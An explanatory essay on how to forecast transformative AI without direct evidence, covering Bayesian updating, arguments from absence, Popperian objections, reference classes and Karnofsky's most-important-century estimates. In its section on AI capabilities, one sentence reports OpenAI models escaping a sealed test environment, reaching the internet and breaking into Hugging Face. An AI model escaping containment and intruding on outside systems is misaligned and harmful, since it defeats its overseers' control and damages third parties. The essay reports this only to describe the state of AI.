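# Predicting transformative AI without direct evidence: base rates, analogies, trends and the comparison with religion

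## What is predicted, who disputes it and what counts as evidence

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. Holden Karnofsky gave this definition in 2016 and later wrote about which side of the debate carries the burden of proof. Proponents, whether they hope for such AI or fear it, think it is likely enough within decades to take seriously. Sceptics doubt that it is coming or that anyone can predict it. Because nobody has seen AI cause such a change, much of the debate is about evidence.

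The essayist Freddie deBoer made the sceptical case in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* in February 2026. He asks people who make extreme claims about AI to "prove, don't predict", and will take those claims seriously when someone can show them to him now, not while they remain beliefs about the future. He thinks the safest assumption is always that tomorrow will be mostly like today. Kevin Kelly raised a similar objection years earlier on his blog, The Technium. He listed five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI and wrote that there was no evidence for them to date, though he allowed that they might come true.

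Proponents reply that nobody can show an event before it happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, illustrates this with a dialogue about a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. The scheme's spokesman tells a crowd that every investor so far has got back 144 per cent after two years. He calls this pure observation and dismisses any warning as theory. His opponent answers that only the past payouts have been observed, so predicting future ones from them requires a theory. The same applies to deBoer's "tomorrow will be mostly like today", which may be a good prediction but cannot be shown in advance either.

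That answers deBoer's demand taken literally, but it is a weaker reply to the computer scientist Cal Newport, whose *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* asks proponents for a mechanism. (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human.) Newport imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference lecturing on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would ask why the speaker expects cloned dinosaurs at all, and would laugh at the answer that genetics is moving fast. A safety researcher who signs himself Steven replied under the essay that the talk would be sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning the animal, and the optimists among them expected success in five years and the doubters in fifteen. Another reader objected that people have long placed fusion power fifteen years away. That objection seems fair, because effort and expert confidence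 are some evidence of success but have accompanied failures too. By this point the argument is at least about facts anyone can check today, and how much they reveal about later decades.

### Three predictions that need different evidence

The claim that transformative AI is coming usually combines the predictions that someone will build very capable AI by some date, that AI will transform society, and that it may cause a catastrophe. People often accept one of these and reject another, and evidence for one can be nearly irrelevant to another.

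Predictions about capability mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks. Definitions differ, and this affects the predicted dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. Other forecasters require AI to equal the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, a much stricter standard. In one survey of AI researchers, the median forecasts for two similar-sounding descriptions of human-level AI were 69 years apart.

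Dated predictions can also be too hedged to test. Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had said AGI "could come as early as 2026", while many academics dismissed such talk as marketing. The word "could" means the prediction would not be wrong if AGI failed to arrive in 2026. If a prediction has a firm definition and a firm date, the relevant evidence is how well systems perform on tests and real work, how fast they improve, and how much computing power and money their developers can still add.

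Whether AI transforms society is a separate question, because a machine can exist for years before it changes much. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when people use it widely, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. The economist's claim can be tested with economic statistics. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer's explanation that he chose economic measures because they are more or less objective, whereas words like AGI let people move the goalposts.

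DeBoer has bet the blogger Scott Alexander, a proponent, that the American economy will still be "normal" in February 2029. The forum user zeshen copied out the terms. For deBoer to win, unemployment must be no higher than 18 per cent, and at least 68 per cent of people aged 25 to 54 must be in the labour force. Real GDP must lie between 30 per cent below and 35 per cent above its level of February 2026. Productivity growth must stay under 8 per cent in every year and 20 per cent over the three years, and no occupational category may lose half its jobs. These margins are wide enough that an economy with 15 per cent unemployment would pass as normal. A win for deBoer would therefore rule out the most extreme upheaval but not considerable disruption. The clause on occupations is oddly strict by comparison, and zeshen, who sides with deBoer on everything else, thinks that some small category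 could easily lose half its jobs.

Catastrophe is the hardest of the three to test. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Pinker (2026), a critic of Alexander, reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has given figures between one in five and one in three, with no date. The usual way to check forecasters is to have them define the event and set a deadline, and then wait. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that this is an unsatisfactory test when the event is everyone's death. He sees more promise in forecasts of smaller AI disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, because people can observe the outcomes and may learn something from them about the larger risk.

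Another approach is to look for intermediate steps. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, searched the record of 2023 to 2025 for things that a takeover by superintelligence would require, among them sustained self-improvement and autonomous strategic awareness, and found none. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, concede that concrete evidence may arrive too late to be useful. They still want to see the reasons behind a probability estimate before any government acts on it, just as they would if someone announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years.

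Some people who reject predictions of superintelligence or extinction still think AI could cause harm. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport denies that today's companies can build superintelligence but expects their attempts to cause "cyber mayhem". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects extinction by 2030 but accepts that AI carries many real risks.

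### Weighing indirect evidence

Direct evidence for a prediction is an observation of the predicted event, so there is none before the event happens, whether the prediction is about transformative AI or next year's harvest. Indirect evidence consists of present or past facts that are more likely if the prediction is true than if it is false, or the reverse. "There is no evidence" is therefore trivially true if it refers only to direct evidence. Anyone who says there is no indirect evidence either is making a substantial claim, and has to examine the facts that might count as such evidence.

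Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the standard way of doing so. It starts from a prior, the probability someone gives to a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. It then uses a likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. With H for the claim and E for the evidence,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

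The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. Someone who gives transformative AI by 2045 a prior of 10 per cent holds odds of 1 to 9. An observation three times as probable if the prediction is true as if it is false moves the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. An observation equally probable either way has a ratio of one and leaves the odds unchanged. The Ponzi scheme's payouts are an example, since both an honest fund and a fraud would have paid their early investors. Yudkowsky's character therefore says that one must ask how common each sort of fund is, which is a question about the prior.

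The rule also shows how two reasonable people can look at the same fact and still disagree widely. If both see an observation with a likelihood ratio of four, a sceptic who started at 1 per cent ends at about 4 per cent, and a proponent who started at 30 per cent ends at about 63 per cent. When the sceptic then says that the evidence is unconvincing, they may really disagree about the prior, and more evidence of the same strength will close the gap only slowly.

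The inputs are still not objective. The likelihood ratio is a judgement because nobody can count how often an observation turns up across many worlds with and without transformative AI. It is also easy to count the same fact more than once. If a model's scores rise on ten similar tests, a single underlying improvement may explain all ten, and multiplying ten likelihood ratios would then greatly overstate the evidence.

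Priors often come from a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one at hand. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened. Forecasting from past cases is called the outside view, and forecasting from the particulars of the present case is called the inside view. DeBoer and Steven both take the outside view, but they choose different reference classes and reach opposite conclusions. DeBoer groups AI with the inflated promises scientists made for the Human Genome Project, while Steven replies to Newport that many technologies once looked like science fiction and were later invented.

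People disagree just as easily when they take the inside view. Newport says that superintelligence, if possible at all, is many technical innovations away. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, says that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has surpassed the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to think the limit is just short of human ability.

### Strong and weak versions of each camp

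How sure people are matters as much as which side they take. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call the two sides "transformationalists" and "skeptics" and divide each into strong and weak. "Strong" and "weak" refer to how far a person will trust claims about the long run, not how large a change they expect.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is a strong transformationalist, who treats radical change as certain. He grants that any single technology follows an S-curve, in which growth looks exponential at first and then slows as it nears a ceiling. But he argues that each technology is replaced by one with a steeper curve, so progress as a whole stays exponential, and he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a weak transformationalist, who considers radical change likely if present trends continue and superintelligence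 is technically feasible, neither of which is guaranteed.

Theodore Modis is a mild sceptic who accepts long-range forecasting and disputes only the shape of the curve. He argues that anything facing competition meets natural limits, so Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an endless exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when growth will level off. The philosopher Margaret Boden is more sceptical. She thinks AGI faces so many obstacles that long-term predictions are either meaningless or a poor use of attention.

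Fisher and Severini trace the split to three questions which, they say, science cannot settle:

- Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could anyone recognise it?
- Over what span of time does it make sense to predict technology?
- Will innovation outrun the bottlenecks that complexity creates, keep level with them, or fall behind?

Fisher and Severini argue that a proponent has to defend a favourable answer to all three questions, and that a strong proponent has to be certain of all three answers, which they compare to faith. This is persuasive against Kurzweil's certainty but sets too high a bar for Bostrom's version, because AI could transform society by doing the work whether or not philosophers call it intelligent, and growth would only have to last long enough, not for ever. The question about bottlenecks is also partly empirical. Fisher and Severini cite a measurement by the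 economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years.

Strong sceptics tend to overlook that if nobody can forecast technology decades ahead, then nobody can say that transformative AI is improbable. DeBoer's claim that the big predictions are "very unlikely to come true" is itself a forecast, so he cannot use Boden's argument to support it.

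### What AI can do in December 2026

Arguments on both sides go out of date quickly. In 2022 Alexander was still debating critics who had noticed that GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model a step beyond GPT-6 solved the Navier–Stokes problem, until then a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. AI systems now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and millions of software developers use them daily. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Sarma and colleagues cite METR's figure of nearly five hours for a leading model in December 2025. In METR's November 2026 report, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Riemer and Peter (2026) recount that during a security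 test in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a sealed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Abilities remain uneven. Alexander expects AI to pass humans at everything eventually, but agrees that for now it is better than people at many things and worse at others.

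## When missing evidence counts against a prediction

AI has not yet changed society as much as the industrial revolution did. People disagree about how much this fact, or any other gap in the evidence, should lower the probability that it eventually will. The answer depends on how likely the evidence was to appear by now if the prediction is true.

Geologists ran into the same problem in the 1890s when they tried to explain boulders in England that did not match the local rock. Most thought that glaciers had carried them there. Henry Howorth, who suggested that some were anchors left by Danish pirates, asked why nobody had found the ridge of debris that a glacier leaves where it stops. Thomas Sheppard answered in 1895 that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". This is the earliest known use of the phrase, which Sheppard credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later,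 Bell himself argued from absence against a theory that the sea had once covered the land. He pointed out that a sea would have left traces all over the country, and geologists had found very few.

Bell's two positions are compatible. Searchers can miss a single ridge of debris, or erosion may have destroyed it, but a sea that covers a country leaves too many traces for nearly all of them to vanish. The philosopher Elliott Sober explained this in terms of probability in 2009. If finding something would support a claim, failing to find it always counts against the claim, but only slightly if a find was unlikely anyway. Fossils form so rarely that palaeontologists thought the coelacanth, a fish, had died out in the Cretaceous, until someone caught a live one off South Africa in 1938.

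Logicians call an inference from missing evidence an argument from ignorance, and textbooks often list it as a fallacy. Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, defends many everyday uses of it. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, reduces the respectable version to two premises: there is no reliable evidence for a claim, and it is reasonable to expect such evidence if the claim is true. Both premises hold if the FBI investigates a suspect thoroughly and finds nothing. They do not both hold if someone concludes that Aristotle never discussed a subject because it is missing from his surviving works, since many of his works are lost. Hinton thinks most disputes of this kind are about the second premise. Kelly's remark that there was no evidence for the assumptions behind superhuman AI supplies only the first.

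Saying there is "no evidence" can also leave unclear whether anyone has looked. The essay *Zvi's Law of No Evidence* gives the example of Bigfoot. The fact that explorers haven't found the creature is evidence against its existence only if they searched for it.

Proponents can misuse missing evidence too. Someone who doesn't know whether a gun is loaded should treat it as loaded, and Walton counts this as an argument from ignorance. Hinton objects that the person has learned only that the gun might be loaded. Similarly, if nobody can show that a future AI system will be safe, that may be a reason to take precautions, but it is no reason to think a catastrophe is more likely than before.

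### A worked example

Economic growth is a useful test, because AI that transformed society would presumably raise it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 essay on the burden of proof, Karnofsky imagines a sceptic who says that if AI were going to revolutionise everything, it should at least be speeding up American growth by now.

Suppose someone gives transformative AI by 2040 a prior of 30 per cent, and that by 2026 no surge in world growth has appeared. To update, they need two more numbers: the chance of a surge by now if the claim is true, and the chance if it is false. Say these are 20 per cent and 2 per cent. The absence of a surge then had a probability of 80 per cent if the claim is true and 98 per cent if it is false, so the new probability is

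$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.80}{0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.98} \approx 0.26$$

Now suppose instead that a surge by 2026 had a 90 per cent chance if the claim is true. Its absence then had only a 10 per cent chance, and the result is

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.10}{0.30 \times 0.10 + 0.70 \times 0.98} \approx 0.04$$

The table adds what would have happened if a surge had appeared.

| Chance of a surge by 2026 if the claim is true | Probability of the claim after no surge | Probability of the claim after a surge |
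|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 81% |
| 90% | 4% | 95% |

The same growth statistics barely change one person's mind and almost settle the matter for another, perhaps because the two disagree about how AI would transform an economy. Someone who expects a gradual process lasting decades should have expected faster growth well before 2040, and should treat its absence as serious evidence against their prediction. Its absence is much weaker evidence against the view that growth will jump only once machines can do nearly all the work that people do.

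The first row does not favour the proponent, even though a surge would have raised the probability by 51 points and its absence lowers it by only 4. On these numbers, a surge had only about a 7 per cent chance of happening, so the average of the two updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each was, is the original 30 per cent. The same is true of any evidence, so an observation and its absence cannot both support the same claim.

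Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, seems to have broken this rule in 1942 when he said that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all, because it suggested that they were preparing a coordinated attack. Actual sabotage would surely have convinced him that they were a threat too. Someone who predicts transformative AI makes the same mistake if they would take booming growth as proof that AI is transforming the economy and flat growth as a sign that a sudden change is coming.

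There is a partial defence of Warren, though, which also applies to AI. Suppose that an organised network of saboteurs, a disorganised one and no saboteurs at all were equally likely, and that only the disorganised network would have acted early. A few months without sabotage then rule out the disorganised network, and the chance of an organised one rises from a third to a half. The chance that there are any saboteurs still falls, from two thirds to a half.

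The 30 per cent in the growth example can be divided in the same way into 15 per cent for a gradual transformation, which would have had a 38 per cent chance of a surge by now, and 15 per cent for a sudden one, which would have had a 2 per cent chance. (The average chance is still 20 per cent.) When no surge appears, the gradual version falls to 10 per cent and the sudden version rises to nearly 16. A proponent may reasonably conclude that the change, if it comes, is now more likely to be sudden, but must also become less confident that it will come by 2040.

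### The event, its early signs and a theory

The evidence that sceptics say is missing may be the event itself, early signs of it, or a tested theory that predicts it, and each needs to be considered separately.

The absence of transformative AI so far is almost no evidence against predictions that it will arrive later. People who expect it in 2040 and people who expect it never to arrive both expect to see none in 2026, so the likelihood ratio between their views is one. Its absence does count against a forecast that gave some chance to the years already past. If someone in 2020 gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2026, that possibility has been ruled out, and the remaining probabilities need adjusting.

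If transformative AI is on its way, some early signs should appear first, such as faster economic growth or AI systems that complete longer tasks. The absence of these signs can count against the prediction, and the growth example shows how to work out by how much. People can check whether the signs have appeared by studying current AI systems and the economy.

Nobody has a tested theory of which abilities a machine needs to transform an economy, or of how much computing power would produce them. Newport is complaining about this gap when he demands a mechanism. The gap is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure of a date, because without a theory the probability should be spread over many dates, including "never". For the same reason, a sceptic who gives transformative AI a 1 per cent chance by 2100 should probably raise that estimate, just as someone who gives it a 95 per cent chance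 by 2035 should lower theirs.

A missing theory is also a missing early sign in one case, when the prediction is that transformative AI will arrive soon. If it were two years away, we might expect the engineers building it to be able to describe most of the remaining steps. Even this is not certain, since steam engines worked for a century before anyone developed the thermodynamics that explains them.

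### Whether anyone can predict future knowledge

Some critics go further and say that nobody could have the relevant theory in advance. The philosopher Karl Popper made this argument against theories, Marxism among them, that claimed to know where history was going. An article on Mises Wire sets it out in three steps:

1. The growth of knowledge influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods.
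3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

The physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, defended the second step in an interview with Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*. He argued that in 1900 scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could produce energy. Predicting nuclear power then would have required already knowing about it, which is a contradiction. Deutsch added that even if people had somehow been told about nuclear power, they might have wrongly predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, because they could not foresee an environmental movement that opposed it.

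Deutsch does not think that assigning probabilities helps. In a book passage that Zender quotes, Deutsch writes that no good explanation can predict even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. He therefore rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, which in his terms is a prophecy. He accepts a calculated probability that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, which he counts as a prediction because it is based on a good explanation of how asteroids move.

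This is also an objection to the worked example's method. Deutsch accepts Bayes' theorem but denies that theories have probabilities. In his view, people learn by proposing conjectures and criticising them. However, much of the reasoning about missing evidence still works without probabilities. The lack of a surge in growth is a serious criticism of a theory that implies growth should have surged by now, but not of one that allowed for either result.

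The usual reply to Popper is that a forecaster doesn't need to know the solution to a problem to predict that it will be solved. The contradiction in Deutsch's nuclear case arises only if the forecast has to include the discovery itself. In 1900 nobody had thought of nuclear power, whereas people have been thinking about machines with human-level intelligence for decades.

Deutsch makes forecasts of this kind himself. Walker asked him about a passage in his book that discusses defeating ageing within the next few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that it would be a mistake if he had phrased it as a prophecy, but he defended it as a conjecture, on the grounds that no known law limits human lifespan and that the processes known to kill people are physical faults that people could undo with enough knowledge. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which hosted a talk by Deutsch, listed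 among his points that AGI is inevitable, but very hard and with no sign of being imminent. Deutsch also praises a book for explaining why the Soviet system could not last, although it predicted the fall for around 1984, a few years too early.

Popper's admirers disagree about which predictions count as prophecy. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani argues against Brett Hall, a fellow Popperian who holds that every prediction involving people is prophecy. Hall's view would rule out much ordinary planning, and Deutsch's own examples do not fit it.

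The reply to Popper succeeds, but it defends the forecast that somebody will eventually build AGI much better than the forecast that somebody will build it by 2040. Deutsch's reasoning about ageing shows only that nothing known prevents a solution, and a soluble problem can stay unsolved for centuries. Predicting when it will be solved requires further evidence, such as how long similar problems took or how fast the work is advancing.

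Sceptics do not gain much from the argument either. Deutsch's claim that AGI shows no sign of being imminent relies on signs appearing beforehand. In 1900 there was no sign of nuclear power, and the first reactor ran in 1942. If decisive discoveries are unforeseeable, we should expect no warning whether the discovery is near or far, so the lack of warning is only weak evidence that it is far.

### Extraordinary claims

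A more familiar objection is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Harris applies this maxim to the singularity in summarising a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad. In the singularity, AI would improve itself until, within years or even months, it was many times more intelligent than any human. Thorstad concludes that people should consider this unlikely unless stronger evidence emerges.

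In Bayesian terms, an extraordinary claim has a very low prior, and extraordinary evidence has a very high likelihood ratio. A claim that starts with a probability of one in a thousand needs a ratio of 999 to reach even odds. A single decisive observation could supply that, but so could ten independent observations with a ratio of two each, because their ratios multiply to 1,024. Extraordinary evidence can therefore consist of many ordinary pieces of evidence, provided they are independent.

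Read this way, the maxim is correct, but it doesn't settle which claims are extraordinary. That depends partly on the exact prediction. In the discussion under Harris's summary, one reader distinguishes AI that can do most economically useful tasks from AI that can overpower all of humanity. Another suggests an intermediate claim, that the world economy will grow more than tenfold within a decade. Stronger claims have lower priors, so evidence too weak to establish the singularity may still be enough to establish transformative AI.

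A third reader asked what evidence, short of the event itself, would convince Thorstad. That is fair to ask of anyone who uses the maxim, because a sceptic who cannot name any such evidence has gone back to demanding direct evidence.

### Karnofsky's attempt to find the prior

In his essay, Karnofsky asks why predictions of transformative AI seem too wild to believe. He suggests that this kind of reaction usually comes from a simple way of looking at a claim that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, if a founder says their company will be the next Google, people think of all the start-ups that did not become Google. This gives them a low prior, and the founder has to show what is different about their company.

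He applies this to his own forecasts about PASTA, his name for AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. In 2021 he estimated the chance of AI close enough to PASTA to count as transformative at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If such AI arrives, he sees at least an even chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least an even chance that whatever replaces them can create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years. Combining these estimates, he puts the chance that this is the "most important century", in one sense or another, at 15 to 30 per cent.

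The simplest objection is that few of the many centuries can be the most important. The philosopher William MacAskill has made a similar argument. Humans have existed for 50,000 to 5 million years, or 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the total doubles, and a century picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, as Karnofsky thinks it might, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

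Karnofsky says this is close to what used to be his own biggest hesitation. His main answer is that the present century is not a random draw. If billions of years lie ahead, people alive now are among the very earliest humans, and early centuries are more likely to shape the rest. Populations were also tiny for most of the past, and technology hardly advanced. He thinks it reasonable to expect a galaxy-wide civilisation to begin within the next 100,000 years, or 1,000 centuries, so he gives each century a chance of about 1 in 1,000.

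He acknowledges that this is still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate. To reach that estimate he needs a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430, so he points to other unusual features of the present. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and science may have advanced more in the last five centuries than in all the time before. Growth at the current rate cannot continue for more than about another 80 centuries. The first programmable general-purpose computers appeared less than a century before AI that could compete with humans at recognising speech and images.

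These facts show that the present is unusual, but growth, science and computing are too closely connected to count as three separate pieces of evidence. The facts also don't single out this century, since the twentieth century had rapid growth too and the twenty-second may as well. If growth has to end at some point in the next 80 centuries and nothing else is known about when, the chance that it ends in any given century is about 1 in 80. That figure is generous as a chance of being especially important, because growth could end in stagnation without making any century so. Even starting from 1 in 80, Karnofsky needs evidence with a likelihood ratio between about 14 and 34 to reach his estimate, and most of that evidence would have to come from AI itself.

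The objection, however, is aimed at a different claim. AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did without making this the most important century of all. So a low prior for founding a galactic civilisation is a reason to doubt the last step in Karnofsky's argument, but it has little bearing on the two-thirds probability he gives to transformative AI by 2100. A more relevant prior is Tom Davidson's estimate, which Karnofsky cites. It puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at 20 per cent, based on little more than how long and how hard people have been trying to build it.

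Slow economic growth is another reason for a low prior. The economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, while PASTA might imply 100 per cent a year or more. Karnofsky finds this argument reasonable, and it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. He replies that growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, and that one model extending this pattern implies explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. But he admits in his notes that scholars dispute whether the data show steady acceleration or a few separate eras with different growth rates. He also quotes the model's author, who says that it cannot fully accommodate an event as sudden as the industrial revolution and that readers should take its projection loosely. The long record makes very fast growth less outlandish, but these caveats make it poor support for a date.

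Karnofsky disputes the claim that technologists have always promised AI too soon. He says that the history contains one main period of excessive hope for human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973, and that the boom of the early 1980s was more about narrow commercial systems. That record counts less against new predictions than a long series of failures would. Karnofsky discloses that this account of the history, Davidson's estimate and the work on growth all came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation he helped to run. They could still be right, but they are not independent checks on his view.

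Karnofsky's weakest answer is to the observation that people have always thought their own cause hugely important, and that most of them must have been mistaken. He says the test is whether the arguments and the people behind this claim are better than usual, and that anyone who has read this far into his series is well placed to judge. But those readers are not a neutral group, since people who found the idea absurd will mostly have stopped earlier. He is more careful about expert opinion, saying only that no field of experts studies the question, so no consensus supports or contradicts him.

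Karnofsky complains that objections like these last two, which dismiss a claim because it resembles other people's causes or lacks expert backing, are too general. Some people may live in the most important century, and a rule that rejects every such claim unless the evidence is overwhelming would reliably mislead them. A sceptic can answer that the rule is right in every other century, so if there are a thousand centuries it is wrong only once, which is an excellent record for a rule about what to believe. That one mistake could still do great harm, which is a reason to take precautions, as people do with a gun that might be loaded, but it does not make the claim more probable.

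## Base rates: how often similar things have happened

Many forecasters recommend a base rate as the least arbitrary starting point for a prior. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote in 1993 that the outside view, which estimates from similar cases, is much more likely to be realistic than the inside view, which estimates from the details of the case at hand, when people apply both with equal skill. Some of the best-known evidence comes from experiments on students and their coursework.

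Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses when they would submit them. On average, the students expected to need another 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. The students also gave a date assuming everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half met it. The predictions were still informative, since students who expected to take longer did take longer. *Backward planning*, a later paper, cites studies that found the same bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

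In another experiment, students spoke their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71 per cent of the thoughts were plans for doing the work, and only 7 per cent concerned earlier assignments. Buehler and colleagues then tried to get students to use their past experience, giving 123 of them a computer exercise due in one or two weeks. Those who only recalled how earlier assignments had gone were still too optimistic. Others also had to describe how they might end up finishing this exercise at their usual time. On average, they predicted they would take 7.0 days and took 7.0.

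This is good evidence that people neglect their own records, but it does not show that the record alone is the better guide. Predictions in the successful group still missed by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 days among students who had no special instructions. The errors had only become as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. The students remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline. If they had simply predicted that, they would have been about two and a half days too pessimistic, a bigger bias than the 1.3 days of optimism in the group without instructions.

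Base rates are useful here because each student has done many assignments, and much the same things delay all of them, such as other deadlines and procrastination. Past completion dates include the effects of obstacles that nobody foresaw and that a plan therefore leaves out. Forecasters can treat large projects the same way. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, an article for project managers, describes how to collect similar projects, work out the distribution of their costs or durations, and compare the new project with them. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has done this with a large sample of predicted and actual costs.

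For AI, these results apply most directly to a company's own schedule. A company that expects to finish a system in two years is much like a student who expects to finish a thesis in a month, and the thesis students took about 1.6 times as long as they expected. The results are much less useful for predicting whether a project will succeed at all, because all but four of those students submitted within two semesters. A base rate for transformative AI needs a different set of cases, and people disagree about which ones to use.

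### The reference class problem

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out that a single event belongs to many classes, and that the probability it is given may depend on which class is used. Fifty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners die at different rates, and one man can belong to all three groups. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But there may be too few fifty-year-old smokers who run marathons to provide reliable statistics, and the advice doesn't help anyone choose between smokers and marathon runners, since neither group contains the other.

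In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this problem also affects people who don't define probability as a frequency. Someone who thinks of probability as a degree of belief must still decide which facts about the man the belief should depend on. In Hájek's view probabilities are always relative to some class or condition, so it may be a mistake to look for a single probability that the man will die this year. A life insurer still has to pick a number, which is tolerable because the plausible classes are large and their death rates are not wildly different. For transformative AI, the proposed classes imply answers ranging from "never" to "overdue".

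### Three classes for one prediction

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a reference class in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) of four moments when a faster kind of growth began with little warning: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. On Hanson's figures, brain size doubled every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He concluded that another such change was perhaps overdue, and that it would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month.

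Someone who accepts this class can still reach a different answer. The three earlier changes sped up growth by factors of about 148, 267 and 57. Dividing 15 years by these numbers gives a doubling time between three weeks and three months, mostly longer than Hanson's range. The class also mixes brain size with the size of populations and economies, and it has only four members. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson conceded that his theory was less testable than those in the physical sciences.

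Hanson used the same reference class to argue that no single AI in somebody's basement would take over the world, because early adopters of each new way of growing had gained less of an advantage each time. Yudkowsky, who was worried about that possibility, replied with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*, in which Plato reasons from sleeping and waking to life after death. He argues that a base rate carries over only between cases with similar causes. Someone who always finishes their Christmas shopping a day early can expect to do so again, but not to finish writing a textbook a day early.

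Hanson answered in *Parsing The Parable* that he had never called his reference class the only or best one, or said that it outweighed every inside view. He added that uncertainty weakens both methods, because anyone who reasons about the inner workings of a future AI also has to pick a few factors and guess their values. This is a good point against detailed scenarios of an AI takeover, which can look better founded than a crude historical comparison only because they contain more steps.

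In 2010, a user of the forum LessWrong called taw took a harder line. Taw put the singularity in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", many of them religious, and gave their success rate as zero. Some readers objected that farming and industry had each brought a new world. But taw was counting beliefs, so those changes count as successes only if someone predicted them. Taw didn't list the beliefs, so nobody can check that the success rate is zero.

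Even an unbroken record of failure would not justify a probability of zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* failures in a row. After a hundred failed prophecies, the next would have about a 1 per cent chance of coming true, if it were no better founded than the others.

Yudkowsky replied to both of them in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He proposed a third class, huge changes in how the world produces complex things, with two members: the origin of life, and the point at which human design joined evolution. Judging by this class, people who expect things to continue roughly as before will end up looking far too conservative. He made this argument to show how easy such arguments are to make, not to have anyone accept it, and he called trading them "reference class tennis". Whatever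 happens with AI, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the invention of agriculture, the origin of life or a failed apocalypse.

Yudkowsky explains the homework experiments by comparing a student's next completion date to another ball drawn from a barrel that has already supplied many similar balls. The past cases are as similar to the new one as they are to each other. He suggests testing other classes by removing the labels, listing the bare events, and asking how much we can learn from them about the event in question. By this test, we seem to learn little about a machine that improves itself from some facts about the growth of brains, hunters and farmers. He would rather reason about causes, and accepts that this yields only weak and vague predictions.

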